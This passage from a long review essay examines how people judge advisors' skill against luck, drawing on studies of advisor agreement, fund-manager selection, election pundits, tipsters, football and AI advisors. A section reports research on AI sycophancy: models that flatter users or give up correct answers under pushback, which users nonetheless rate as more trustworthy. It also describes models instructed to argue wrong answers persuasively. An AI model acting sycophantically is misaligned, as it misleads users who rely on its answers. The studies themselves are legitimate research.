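People can also judge an advisor by comparing the advisor's answers with their own, which works if they judge independently of the advisor and do better than chance. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants seem to have done this. They rated advisors who were right 80% of the time as more competent than those who were right 60% of the time, and followed their advice more, with no clear difference between participants who got feedback and those who didn't. In the group without feedback, the effect on ratings could have been chance (p = 0.07), but the effect on how far people followed the advice was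 clearer.

Pescetelli and Yeung proposed that people count agreement more heavily when they are sure of their own answer. This is good reasoning if their confidence is well calibrated. Suppose a judge wants to know whether an advisor is right 80% or 60% of the time. If the judge is 95% sure of an answer, the better advisor will agree with probability

0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.77

and the worse one with probability 0.59. Agreement then multiplies the odds that this is the better advisor by 1.31, and disagreement multiplies them by 0.56. If the judge is only 55% sure, the probabilities are 0.53 and 0.51, so neither agreement nor disagreement says much.

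Judging advisors by how often they agree with you fails when you are confident without good reason. An investor whose market calls are no better than coin flips will agree with any independent advisor half the time. If this investor feels 95% sure of every call, one agreement and one disagreement together multiply the investor's estimated odds that the advisor is skilled by 0.73. The investor will gradually lose faith in skilled and unskilled advisors alike, and will rate highest those who happened to agree most often.

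### How shared errors mislead people

Agreement is also misleading when the advisor and the client tend to make the same mistakes, perhaps because they read the same news. To test this, Pescetelli and Yeung repeated the dot-counting task with 46 people and four new advisors. Participants were right on about 70% of trials, and the researchers set how often each advisor agreed with a participant's right and wrong answers.

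| Advisor | Agrees when the participant is right | Agrees when the participant is wrong | Advisor's accuracy | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, agrees often | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agrees less | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, agrees often | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agrees less | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% |

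Without feedback, participants rated advisors who agreed often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on the ratings. The accurate advisor who agreed less often contradicted five in six of the participants' wrong answers, while the inaccurate one who agreed often contradicted one in six. Both supported correct answers equally often, so participants tended to give the lower rating to the advisor who was much more useful to them.

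Feedback helped participants recognize accurate advisors, whom they rated much higher than inaccurate ones. But when two advisors were equally accurate, participants who received feedback gave higher ratings to the one who agreed with them more often, and followed that advisor more.

The experiment also provides some evidence that people weight agreement by their own confidence. Without feedback, participants followed accurate advisors slightly more than inaccurate ones who agreed just as often. Someone who only counted agreements could not have told these advisors apart. But people are usually surer when they are right, and the accurate advisors agreed with more of their right answers. The effect was small and only just statistically significant.

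### AI systems that agree too much

An AI system may agree with a user because its developers trained it on ratings from people who like agreement. Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter users *sycophancy*. A system that supports whatever view the user states is as likely to agree when the user is wrong as when the user is right, so its agreement is no evidence for the view. The same is true of Goldman's expert who follows another regardless of the truth.

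People may nevertheless take this agreement as a sign of competence. *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction* (2025) reports that participants rated a model as more competent when it shared their opinion on the topic discussed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared sycophantic and non-sycophantic responses to people's conflicts with others. Participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality, both in imagined situations and in live conversations. They also trusted the sycophantic model's ability and reliability more, and said they were more likely to use it again.

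Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured both how a model behaved and what users thought of it. They used instructions to create an "objective" version of the model, told to put accuracy before agreement, and two sycophantic versions, and they also tested the model without such instructions. All four did about equally well on a general knowledge test. But when a simulated user kept arguing for wrong answers on another test, the objective version ended up right 82% of the time, the uninstructed model 60% and the most sycophantic version 9%.

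Naveed and Fain then had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether governments should ban single-use plastics, each with one of the four versions. On a five-point scale, people rated their trust in the objective version at 3.73 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary one. They also found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. In a separate study, 198 people used the model's feedback to improve emails they had written, and the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions.

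This suggests that user ratings are a poor guide to whether an AI system will stick to a correct answer when a user pushes back. It doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers, because the researchers measured accuracy on factual tests that the participants never saw, and the policy questions had no agreed answer. The instructions also changed both the model's tone and how often it agreed, so people may have disliked its tone rather than the disagreement itself.

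Users did not trust the two sycophantic versions significantly more than the ordinary one. The ordinary version already agreed with users' stated views 72% to 80% of the time on tests with two possible answers, so more agreement may have had little room to increase trust.

Too much flattery can make an AI system seem less competent. In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, Yu and Rau (2026) showed 1,003 people AI responses to conflicts at work or in personal life. The responses ranged from critical to extremely flattering. People gave the highest ratings of trust and competence to neutral or mildly supportive responses, and lower ratings when the AI strongly took the user's side or praised the user lavishly. The drop was especially clear for conflicts at work.

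Yu and Rau's results may differ from Cheng and colleagues' because the flattery was more obvious. Yu and Rau made their most extreme responses effusive, and their participants read about invented conflicts. People may find it harder to notice agreement that sounds reasonable and supports their own side. Yu and Rau cite an experiment by Bo and colleagues in which people found it harder to correct their misconceptions when using a sycophantic AI system, even though they didn't clearly recognise that it was agreeing too much.

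## Field evidence on fund managers, pundits and tipsters

Investors stake their savings on an advisor's skill, and a pension fund may hand a single manager $200 million, while participants in experiments rarely stake more than a few dollars. Real clients therefore have much more reason to work out who is skilled and who has been lucky. Their choices also leave records. But researchers can't control what these clients know, and usually can't find out what they believe.

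### Money follows recent returns

Institutional Investor magazine describes work by Scott Stewart, a former portfolio manager, and three colleagues, who used data on 7,000 institutional money managers from 1985 to 2000. The managers who did best in one year typically took in almost twice as much new money as those who did worst. The next year, they trailed those who had done worst by 3.2 percentage points, and over three years they trailed by 1.9 points a year. *Absence of Value*, by Stewart, Neumann and colleagues, used data for 1984 to 2007 and again found that investment products that received money went on to do worse than products that lost it.

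Clients most often gave performance as their reason for changing managers, and in Stewart's data the latest year's return mattered especially. One year's return is weak evidence of skill. The manager in the earlier example beats the benchmark by an average of 1.5 points a year, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A manager with no skill and the same standard deviation would do better than that manager in about 42% of years.

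### Whether good returns last

Chasing returns would make sense if funds that did well kept doing well. S&P Dow Jones Indices, which earns money from index funds and so has an interest in the answer, regularly ranks actively managed US funds against their peers and checks which ones keep their places. It counts funds that later closed, because leaving them out would distort the results. The table shows the latest figures for funds that invest in large companies, from *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* by Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues. The last column shows the figures expected if each year's ranking were drawn at random.

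| Starting group | Had to stay there in | Share that did | Expected from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarter in 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | 28.9% | 6.25% |
| Top half in 2023 | 2024 and 2025 | 49.4% | 25% |
| Top quarter in 2021 | each year from 2022 to 2025 | 0% | 0.4% |
| Top half in 2021 | each year from 2022 to 2025 | 4.5% | 6.25% |

An investor would conclude that skill is common from the first two rows alone, or that it doesn't exist from the last two. The zero is weaker evidence against skill than it looks. The top quarter in 2021 contained 164 funds, so by luck alone, fewer than one of them on average would have stayed there for four more years, and there was about an even chance that none would.

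Of the funds in the top half in both 2021 and 2022, only 12% were in the top half again in 2023, but 82% of the top-half funds of 2023 stayed there in 2024. Both figures would be near 50% if each fund's luck were drawn independently each year. The most likely explanation is that funds with similar holdings rise and fall together, so a few swings in the market reorder the whole ranking.

Such swings can make past losers look like a better choice than past winners. Of the large-cap funds in the top quarter from the end of 2019 to the end of 2022, only 6% were in the top quarter for the next three years, compared with 49% of the funds that had been in the bottom quarter. But buying the worst funds isn't reliable either. Over two consecutive five-year periods, 6% of the bottom quarter rose to the top quarter, while 14% of the top quarter stayed there.

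Ganti and colleagues say that if performance is random, about half of the funds in the top half over one five-year period should be there again in the next, and that the results fall well short of this. Among all US equity funds, 30% of the top half repeated. However, 36% of the top half had closed, merged or changed style, so they couldn't have repeated however skilled their managers were. Of the funds that remained, 47% were in the top half again, which is close to what luck would produce.

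Some bond funds were more likely to stay near the top. Among funds that buy high-yield bonds, which pay more because the borrowers are riskier, 47% of the top quarter stayed there over consecutive five-year periods. That group had only 38 funds, and lower fees or consistently taking more risk could produce the same pattern as skill.

S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Canada Persistence Scorecard* shows a similar difference between short and long periods. In five of seven categories, more funds than expected by chance stayed in the top quarter for three consecutive years. But in all seven, fewer funds than expected by chance stayed in the top half over two consecutive five-year periods.

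Poor performance may be more informative than good performance. In the US data, 23% of the worst-performing quarter of equity funds merged or closed within the next five years, compared with 10% of the best-performing quarter. One reason a fund might keep doing badly is high fees, which the manager deducts every year regardless of luck.

### Pension funds that hire winners

Goyal and Wahal (2008), in *The Selection and Termination of Investment Managers by Plan Sponsors*, studied 3,400 plan sponsors from 1994 to 2003. Plan sponsors are the organisations responsible for pension funds and similar pools of money, and unlike ordinary savers, they choose managers professionally. They hired managers who had recently beaten their benchmarks by a wide margin, but those managers did not continue to beat them after being hired.

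LeCompte's *Hiring and Firing Investment Managers* gives figures from a 2006 draft of the study, which used a slightly different sample. Managers hired to invest in US shares beat their benchmarks by a total of 12.0% in the three years before they were hired and 0.7% in the three years after. Managers of foreign shares kept much more of their lead, beating their benchmarks by 15.5% before and 9.8% after. Sponsors of large plans also chose better than average. So the draft doesn't show that past returns are useless in every market, or that nobody can pick a good manager.

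The evidence on firing is less clear than the evidence on hiring. Sponsors also fire managers for reasons other than poor returns, such as a merger or the departure of a star stock picker. Even managers fired for poor returns had generally underperformed by too little to rule out chance. According to Institutional Investor, fired and newly hired managers both roughly matched their benchmarks for two years. After three years, the fired managers were 3.3 points ahead of their benchmarks and the hired ones were 1 point ahead.

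The results suggest that switching managers brought sponsors no visible gain, while the costs were certain. One consultant quoted by the magazine put the cost of searches, advice and trading at 2% to 5% of the money moved. The results are not strong enough to conclude that sponsors should hire the managers that others fire.

A comparison with benchmarks also leaves out the managers a sponsor could have hired instead. For 5,245 hiring decisions that US sponsors made between 2002 and 2017, Goyal, Wahal and Yavuz (2023), in *Choosing Investment Managers*, listed the other managers who offered the same kind of investment in the same year. A typical manager on such a list had about a 1% chance of being hired.

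Over the three years before the decision, the managers who got the job had beaten the alternatives by a total of 3.71 percentage points. Over the next three years, they trailed by 0.93 points, with a 95% range of roughly 0.2 to 1.6.

Some of the original lead should have disappeared even if the sponsors were choosing sensibly. If managers' true advantages differ by about 1 point a year and luck varies by 5 points a year, only about a tenth of any difference over three years reflects skill, so a lead of 3.71 points should shrink to about 0.4. The sponsors' choices did worse than that, and worse than a random pick from the list.

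Public pension funds account for the whole shortfall. Their managers trailed the alternatives by 1.17 points, while the managers chosen by other sponsors did about as well as the alternatives. Goyal and colleagues note that public plans have well-documented governance problems. The officials who choose a manager don't bear the losses, and a manager with a good recent record may be easier to defend to a board. Wahal also suggested to Institutional Investor that sponsors may switch managers to show that they are doing something. A hiring decision therefore isn't a pure measure of which managers officials think are skilled.

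Personal connections mattered too. A manager who had a connection with the sponsor was about 18% more likely to get the job than one who had none, and a manager with a strong connection was 69% more likely. By comparison, a manager in the top quarter for past performance was about 29% more likely to get it than one in the bottom quarter. The connected managers whom sponsors hired did no better than the unconnected ones and charged no less, although sponsors may think they know more about managers they have met.

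One study of the fund menus in employers' retirement plans found evidence to the contrary. According to a summary by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, the funds employers added did significantly better over one and three years than the funds they removed. Most of the benefit came from removing bad funds. Both groups did worse than a benchmark of the same style, but the removed funds did much worse. In both groups, funds with high fees also tended to do worse. These employers seem to have used past records quite well when dropping funds, but much less well when choosing them.

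### The argument that chasing returns is rational

Investors haven't necessarily mistaken luck for skill when the managers they choose do no better than others afterwards. Berk and Green (2004) showed this in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* with a model in which managers differ in skill, and investors learn about it from past returns and quickly move money to the winners, yet past returns can't predict future ones.

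The model relies on the idea that skill is harder to use on a large scale. A manager who finds a few underpriced shares can invest $100 million in them easily, but investing $10 billion would push up their prices, so the manager has to add less promising ones. A simplified version is

expected return above the index = skill − fee − (cost of size × size of fund)

Suppose investors think a manager can beat the index by 3 points a year with a very small fund. The fee is 1 point, and each $1 billion in the fund lowers the return by half a point. Investors add money until the fund reaches $4 billion, when they no longer expect to beat the index (3 − 1 − 0.5 × 4 = 0). If a good year then raises their estimate of the manager's skill to 3.5 points, they add another $1 billion, and the expected return above the index is zero again.

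The investors were right to respond to the good year, and right about the manager's skill, even though their new money earned no more than it would have in an index fund. The manager gained instead, because a 1% fee brings in $40 million from a $4 billion fund and $50 million from a $5 billion one. A less skilled manager with a smaller fund would also have an expected return equal to the index's. An outsider who compared the two managers' later returns would find no difference, and might wrongly conclude that neither was skilled or that both were equally skilled. In this model, a fund's size is a better guide to its manager's skill than its later returns are.

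Berk and Green fitted an earlier version of the model to data on fund flows and closures and found the data consistent with 80% of managers having enough skill to earn back their fees. The estimate depends on the model being right. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that the model gets one step wrong, because investment gains and losses also change a fund's size and can move it away from its best size before investors add or withdraw money. Farnsworth offers a different model in which investors still learn from returns whether managers have the skill they claim.

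Berk and Green's argument fits the private pension sponsors well, whose managers did no better or worse than the alternatives after being hired. It doesn't explain why public sponsors' choices did worse, because rational investors would have stopped adding money before that point. Goyal and colleagues also doubt that size was the problem. The typical new contract added only 0.1% to the manager's existing assets, and they cite research that found no evidence that individual funds do worse as they grow. But a manager may win many contracts at once after a few good years, so the small size of a typical contract doesn't rule out growth as the cause.

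The model also depends on investors leaving bad funds. Berk and Tonks (2007), in *Return Persistence and Fund Flows in the Worst Performing Mutual Funds*, found that the worst performers kept doing badly if they had done badly for two years in a row, and traced this to investors who were unwilling to withdraw their money. This supports the idea that flows normally make returns unpredictable, since returns stayed predictable where investors left their money in. But it also shows that some investors ignore a bad record they would benefit from acting on.

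### What investors learn from the stars

Investors trying to measure skill would adjust a fund's return for factors unrelated to skill. Suppose a fund holds shares that tend to move 1.5 times as much as the market. If the market beats cash by 10 points, the fund should beat cash by about 15 without any skill. If the fund beats cash by only 13, an investor should think slightly less of the manager, even though the fund beat the market.

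Two influential studies had found that investors do adjust fund returns for risk, at least in part. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2022) re-examined the evidence in *What Do Mutual Fund Investors Really Care About?* and concluded that investors probably don't. In a 2019 draft, the researchers reported that the earlier tests couldn't rule out that investors make no adjustment for risk at all. Investors seemed to follow two simple signals: unadjusted past returns and the one-to-five-star ratings that the research firm Morningstar gives to funds.

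Researchers compared how much money went to the funds ranked best and worst by each performance measure. If investors use a measure, its best funds should attract much more money than its worst. Morningstar's ratings produced a bigger gap than any of the financial models, according to the researchers' summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog.

Two other findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that investors learn about managers' skill. Investors chased past returns in index funds as well as active ones, although index fund managers copy the index and don't pick shares. Ben-David and colleagues also ran falsification tests, which look for a pattern where its supposed cause can't be at work. The patterns that other researchers had taken as signs of learning appeared in these tests too, so they can arise mechanically.

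A change in Morningstar's method provided a test of how investors respond to its ratings. Ben-David, Li and colleagues (2020) explain in *Non-Fundamental Demand and Style Returns* that until June 2002 the ratings made no allowance for a fund's style, such as whether it bought fast-growing companies or cheap ones. If fast-growing companies' shares rose by 22% and a fund that specialised in them rose by 20%, it could earn a high rating in a year when most other shares did badly, despite doing worse than its closest rivals. The same fund would get a lower rating if style were taken into account. Investors chased the ratings under both methods.

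This is good evidence that most of the money doesn't come from people who carefully estimate skill, but weaker evidence that chasing stars costs investors much. Investors may be using the stars as a quick summary of a fund's record, and if it is harder for large funds to beat the index, money that follows the stars could still remove much of a skilled manager's advantage by making the fund larger. Flows also combine many people's decisions, and the totals don't show how many studied the fund and how many bought it because a financial adviser or an advertisement mentioned its five stars.

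### Pundits and the verdict of one election

Fund investors can look up a track record, but people who listen to political pundits usually hear new forecasts without being told how accurate the old ones were. Philip Tetlock measured the accuracy of such forecasts in a study that Kahneman and Klein used as evidence that politics is unpredictable in the long run. Between 1984 and 2003, 284 political analysts, economists, journalists and other experts made about 28,000 testable predictions, such as whether the United States would go to war in the Persian Gulf within ten years. These predictions rarely did better than chance, according to Leong and Zaki's summary.

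That is an average of about 100 predictions per expert. The total is large enough to provide good evidence about the experts as a group, even though many of them were forecasting the same events. It is much weaker evidence about any one of them, and a few could have had real skill without changing the overall result.

Leong and Zaki point out that the media still called these people experts and policymakers still listened to them. This suggests that a reputation for expertise can survive without accurate forecasts. Audiences may not have chosen badly, though, because if hardly anyone beats chance, there may be no better forecaster to pick. People may also value a pundit for explaining what is happening now, which forecast accuracy doesn't measure.

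The 2024 US presidential election shows how much weight people put on a single result. Powdthavee and colleagues describe the attention given before the vote to the rivalry between Nate Silver, a polling analyst, and Allan Lichtman, a professor known for correctly predicting nine of the previous ten elections. Lichtman predicted that Kamala Harris would win, but Donald Trump won.

Lichtman's record before 2024 looks much more impressive when compared with flipping a coin than with picking the favourite. Someone who flipped a coin for each of ten elections would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. But presidential elections often have a favourite, and if favourites win 80% of the time, someone who always picks the favourite has a 38% chance of doing as well.

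By Bayes' rule, Lichtman's miss in 2024 should have changed opinions of his method only a little. His earlier record of nine hits and one miss is about 40 times as likely if the method is right 90% of the time as if he were flipping coins, and the second miss lowers that ratio to about 8. Compared with someone who is right 80% of the time by picking favourites, the ratio was only about 1.4 before the second miss and about 0.7 after it. The earlier record was therefore strong evidence that Lichtman wasn't guessing, but weak evidence that his method beat picking favourites.

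Silver's forecasts need a different kind of test because his election models give each candidate a probability instead of naming a winner. Calling one man right and the other wrong ignores this difference. Suppose one model had given Trump a 50% chance of winning and another had given him 60%. A Trump victory would multiply the odds that the second model was better by only 1.2, and a defeat would multiply them by 0.8, so neither result could show whether a model was good or bad.

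Elections are also too rare for a forecaster to build up a long enough record. By the test used earlier, a forecaster who is right 60% of the time in even contests would need 776 years of presidential elections to stand out from a coin-flipper. State results would provide more data, but they aren't independent, because polling errors often affect many states in the same direction.

### Tipsters, gurus and lottery winners

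A tipster's record contains many more results, but a hit rate is almost meaningless without the odds. Suppose one tipster backs strong favourites at odds that return £1.25 for every £1 staked, and wins 78% of the time. Another backs outsiders at odds that return £5, and wins 21% of the time. The first can truthfully advertise the higher hit rate, but followers lose 2.5p for every £1 they stake, while the second tipster's followers make 5p.

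Judging tipsters by profit instead of hits solves that problem but takes a very long time. At those odds, a tipster with no advantage would win 20% of bets and break even, so the second tipster's edge is one extra win in every hundred bets. Detecting that edge by the same statistical standard as before would take about 12,700 bets, or more than 24 years at ten tips a week.

A large following doesn't prove that an advisor is skilled either. Leong and Zaki cite Shefrin's work on financial "gurus" whom investors trusted even though the gurus predicted the market no better than chance. People may follow a guru because they overestimate the guru's skill, but some may read the predictions for entertainment and never trade on them.

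Lotteries remove most of this doubt, because nobody can be skilled at choosing the winning numbers. The Chinese lottery players mentioned earlier still paid to copy previous winners, so some people will follow others who have only been lucky. But a football tipster might know something, so the lottery evidence doesn't show how often a tipster's followers are making the same mistake.

### Shots that hit the post

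Football offers a cleaner measure of how much people reward luck than any of these records. When a shot hits the post or crossbar, a few centimetres can decide whether it goes in. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, used such shots to test whether a lucky goal changes how people judge the player.

Gauriot and Page write in The Conversation that they collected 2,387 shots that went in and 10,679 that did not. They matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot on the pitch. They found no significant difference in average performance between the players who scored and those who didn't, so an observer could learn nothing about a player's skill from whether a shot off the post went in.

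Sports journalists still gave the scorers much higher ratings for the match, and coaches gave them more playing time in the next one. Fans also rated them more highly, according to a summary from the University of Technology Sydney (2019), where Page worked.

The ratings may not be mistaken, because a journalist who rates a player's match may be describing what the player contributed to the result, and a lucky goal counts as much as a brilliant one. The extra playing time is better evidence of a mistake, because a coach choosing a team for the next match should care about how well each player will play. Gauriot and Page found that the scorers didn't perform better afterwards, and that better expected performance couldn't explain the coaches' choices. But a coach might still pick a recent scorer to please the fans or keep up the team's spirits, so playing time doesn't directly measure what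 the coach believed.

The economist Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle holds that an employer who can't observe effort or skill directly should reward a result only to the extent that it is likely to reflect them. Rewarding a player because a shot went in off the post violates this principle.

Lucky goals helped players most when the goals were critical to the result of the match, and when the players were up and coming rather than established. Giving more weight to a newcomer's lucky goal resembles sensible reasoning, since a real sign of ability should matter more for a newcomer than for a striker whom the coach has seen take hundreds of shots, but a lucky goal isn't a real sign of ability. Giving more weight to critical goals can't be justified even in this way, because a goal that wins a match is no better evidence of the scorer's skill than one that makes it 4–0.

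American Soccer Analysis' *Coaches Reward Goalscorers. But Should They?* looked for the same effect in the US league with a looser comparison between players who scored from a very good chance and players who missed one. The scorers then played an average of 67 minutes, about 10% more than those who missed, and the gap was very unlikely to be random. Both older and younger players benefited. But the scorers may be better finishers, so some of the extra time could be deserved.

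Gauriot and Page also point to research on careers in science, where experts judge other experts. Young researchers in the Netherlands who only just won a postdoctoral grant were 50% more likely to become professors than those who only just missed one. The winners did not publish more in the following years, but they attracted much more funding. Later committees may have taken the first grant as a sign of talent, although the difference between the two groups had been tiny. However, unlike a goal off the post, a grant gives the recipient money and a line on a CV, and either could help a career without anyone misjudging the researcher's ability.

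## Experiments with AI advisors

Researchers have found that people sometimes judge a machine more harshly than a person with the same record, and sometimes more kindly. They may be harsher because a mistake can make a computer seem broken, or kinder because the computer seems to know more than they do. In some of the experiments, every question had a clear right answer, so a wrong answer showed that the advice was bad. In others, participants judged forecasts or investments, where even the best system is often wrong.

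### Learning from clear answers

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with about 1,000 people. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and gave a final answer after each conversation.

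The advisor was usually a language model, and the researchers told it which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" advisor always argued for the right answer, a "mixed" one did so half the time, and an "unhelpful" one never did. In the fifth, every advisor argued against the participant's original answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the advisor's answer in that last conversation.

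| Experiment and advisor | Participant's original answer to the fifth question | Feedback | Helpful | Mixed | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 | Unsure, right or wrong | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 | Unsure, right or wrong | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Sure and right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: GPT-4.5 | Sure and right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3: one-line hint | Sure and right | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
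| 3: one-line hint | Sure and right | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4: GPT-5 | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: another participant | Sure, right or wrong | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Participants learned from the assistant's record when they saw the right answer after each conversation. Without that feedback, the record made no clear difference. In Experiment 3, more people followed the unhelpful assistant than the helpful one (48% versus 38%), but this gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

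In Experiment 3, the researchers picked a question that each participant had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. The 67% who followed the helpful assistant therefore switched from a right answer to a wrong one. Four pieces of good advice had made people easier to mislead on the fifth. The gap between 67% and 21% shows that people learned whom to trust, but not that this improved their answers.

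Participants also learned less than they could have. In Experiment 1, the fifth question was one the participant felt unsure about. After watching the unhelpful assistant get all four previous questions wrong, 61% still took its advice, although they rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% would have switched by chance.

People without feedback noticed some bad advice. In the first four conversations of Experiment 2, when the assistant disagreed with them, they accepted the helpful assistant's answer 83% of the time and the unhelpful assistant's answer 53% of the time. Yet in the fifth conversation they followed both about equally. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

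Pescetelli and Yeung's participants could tell good advisors from bad without feedback by noticing who agreed with them. Jones and colleagues made this impossible. In the first four conversations, each participant had originally answered two questions correctly and two incorrectly, and every assistant agreed with two of the original answers, so agreement did not indicate accuracy.

The feedback in these experiments was also free of noise, since the screen showed the right answer and nobody could blame a miss on bad luck. An advisor who is right 80% of the time would miss four such questions in a row only once in 625 tries, while a fund manager who beats the index in 60% of quarters would trail it for four quarters in a row about once in 39. If people still followed an assistant after four certain errors, an overseer who sees only noisy results will probably find it harder to stop relying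 on a bad system.

Experiment 1, like Experiments 2 and 3, used GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers told the model to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make false statements, so its errors may have been more polished than unintended ones. Participants who used the unhelpful assistant thought it was about as likely to be mistaken as to have been told to mislead them. They weren't paid for correct answers, and might have been more careful if they had been.

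### People against language models

In Experiment 4, GPT-5 advised some participants, and other participants advised the rest. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all five conversations, people ended up with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human advisor's answer 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the advisor argued for what the person already believed.

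In the first conversation, before anyone had seen an advisor's record, 83% of people switched to the model's answer when it disagreed with them, and 50% switched to the human advisor's. A good record then made a large difference for the model but not for the human advisors, and their helpful and mixed versions did about equally well. Trust in the model started so high that it had little room to rise, and it mostly changed by falling when the model made mistakes.

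The human advisors were other participants, arguing for whichever answer the researchers had assigned them, so the results don't show that people prefer AI to human experts. Even when the assigned answer was right, the human advisors made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One told a participant that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. The model's messages were also about four times as long. A human advisor could therefore be right four times in a row and still sound ignorant, which may be why a good record helped them so little.

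The researchers didn't tell participants whether the advisor was a person or a machine, but 94% of those who talked to the model guessed correctly that it was a machine. The higher figure for the model could reflect trust in AI, better arguments, or both.

### Errors at the beginning and errors at the end

Four or five conversations are too few to separate the effect of early results from that of later ones. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) used a longer record with clear right answers. The researchers showed 116 people 40 photographs of insects and similar animals, each with a label that supposedly came from an AI system. Nineteen labels were right and 21 were wrong. Some participants saw the correct labels first and others the wrong ones, and all rated their trust after every five photographs.

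Participants who had studied entomology and saw the system's errors first gave lower trust ratings on average than any other group. Novices trusted the system about equally whether or not the errors came first, presumably because they couldn't recognise many of them.

The average ratings exaggerate the effect. Halfway through, one group had seen 19 correct labels out of 20 and the other had seen none, so even a perfect judge in the first group would have trusted the system more. The changes in people's ratings are better evidence. Knowledgeable participants who saw the correct labels first changed their ratings more than any other group as the errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first changed theirs less, although the system got 19 of its last 20 labels right. As in Jones and colleagues' experiments, people seemed to lose trust more easily than they gained it.

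A bad first week could therefore do lasting damage to a system's reputation with an overseer who knows the field, while an overseer who doesn't may never notice that the week was bad.

### The same returns from a person and a machine

When outcomes are noisy, even an excellent algorithm makes errors that people can see. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) used the term *algorithm aversion* for people's reluctance to use algorithms that forecast better than humans. In five experiments, participants watched an algorithm, a person, both or neither make forecasts, then chose whose future forecasts would decide their pay. According to *Algorithm aversion*, a summary posted on GreaterWrong, people who had seen the algorithm forecast were less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had seen it do better than the human. In one task, the human forecasts had nearly twice as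 much error as the algorithm's.

In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) asked young adults to tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. The participants cared about returns and had no strong preference about who or what earned them. After seeing a mistake, they didn't lose confidence in the algorithm any faster than in the human.

The investors were still slow to move to the algorithm. Germann and Merkle trace this to the investors' inability to separate skill from luck, which can explain the delay even if they don't dislike machines. As in the opening example, the worse of two advisors can easily have the better quarter, and investors who go by the latest return will leave the algorithm each time that happens.

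Experience helps more when the algorithm has a large advantage. In *Reducing algorithm aversion through experience*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) had participants forecast whether a share would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds, with help available from an algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Participants became less averse to the algorithm as they received feedback. A typical record for it, 28 correct forecasts out of 40, multiplies by about 27 the odds that it is right 70% of the time rather than guessing. If it had been right only 55% of the time, a typical record of 22 correct forecasts would have multiplied the odds that it was 55% accurate rather than guessing by just 1.2, so participants would have learned almost nothing about its skill from 40 rounds.

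In *Two distinct and separable processes underlie individual differences in algorithm adherence* (Fenneman, Sickmann and colleagues, 2021), 103 participants each met two human fund managers and two algorithms, and decided 24 times whether to invest with each. The human managers' returns came from real people in an earlier experiment. To remove any difference in performance, the researchers built the algorithms' returns to be almost identical to the human managers' returns.

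On average, participants invested equally often with human and algorithmic managers. But many individuals had a preference, with 45 leaning towards the humans and 46 towards the algorithms. Those who met an algorithm first later invested with algorithms about 7 percentage points more often than with humans, while those who met a human first invested with algorithms about 3 points less often. The returns did not justify either preference. Because each manager in the experiment was a new one, participants seem to have applied their first impression to a whole class of advisor.

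Other studies with financial or forecasting tasks also show little sign of a general aversion to algorithms. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), the average weight of advice was 0.41 for a personal AI and 0.44 for a human expert when people revised their forecasts. In an experiment in *Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (2023), investors knew nothing about the available experts' past earnings and delegated most often to an algorithm.

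### Credit, blame and agreement

*The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013) found a finer difference in which successes and failures people counted. While in a brain scanner, 25 participants bet on whether a person or an algorithm would correctly predict the next move of an invented asset, winning $1 if they bet correctly and losing $1 if they didn't. Each advisor had a fixed accuracy, which participants had to work out from its record.

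When the researchers analyzed all the predictions together, past results affected participants' bets on people and algorithms equally. The researchers then used each participant's experience of the asset to estimate which predictions that participant would have agreed with. When those predictions were correct, participants gave people more credit than algorithms.

Participants also penalized algorithms more than people for some wrong predictions. The paper's abstract says these were predictions that participants agreed with, but one passage in the results says participants disagreed with them. This finding is best treated as tentative because the study had 25 participants and the differences were barely statistically significant.

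Participants should have ignored whether they agreed with an advisor, because an advisor's accuracy in this game didn't depend on what the asset was doing. A perfect judge would have waited for the result and counted a hit or a miss. In the model that best described participants' bets, a participant's opinion of an advisor rose or fell when the advisor made a prediction, depending on whether the participant was likely to agree, and changed again after the result. An overseer who judged a system this way would give it credit for sharing the overseer's view of the market before anyone knew whether that view was right.

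### Reactions to one success or failure

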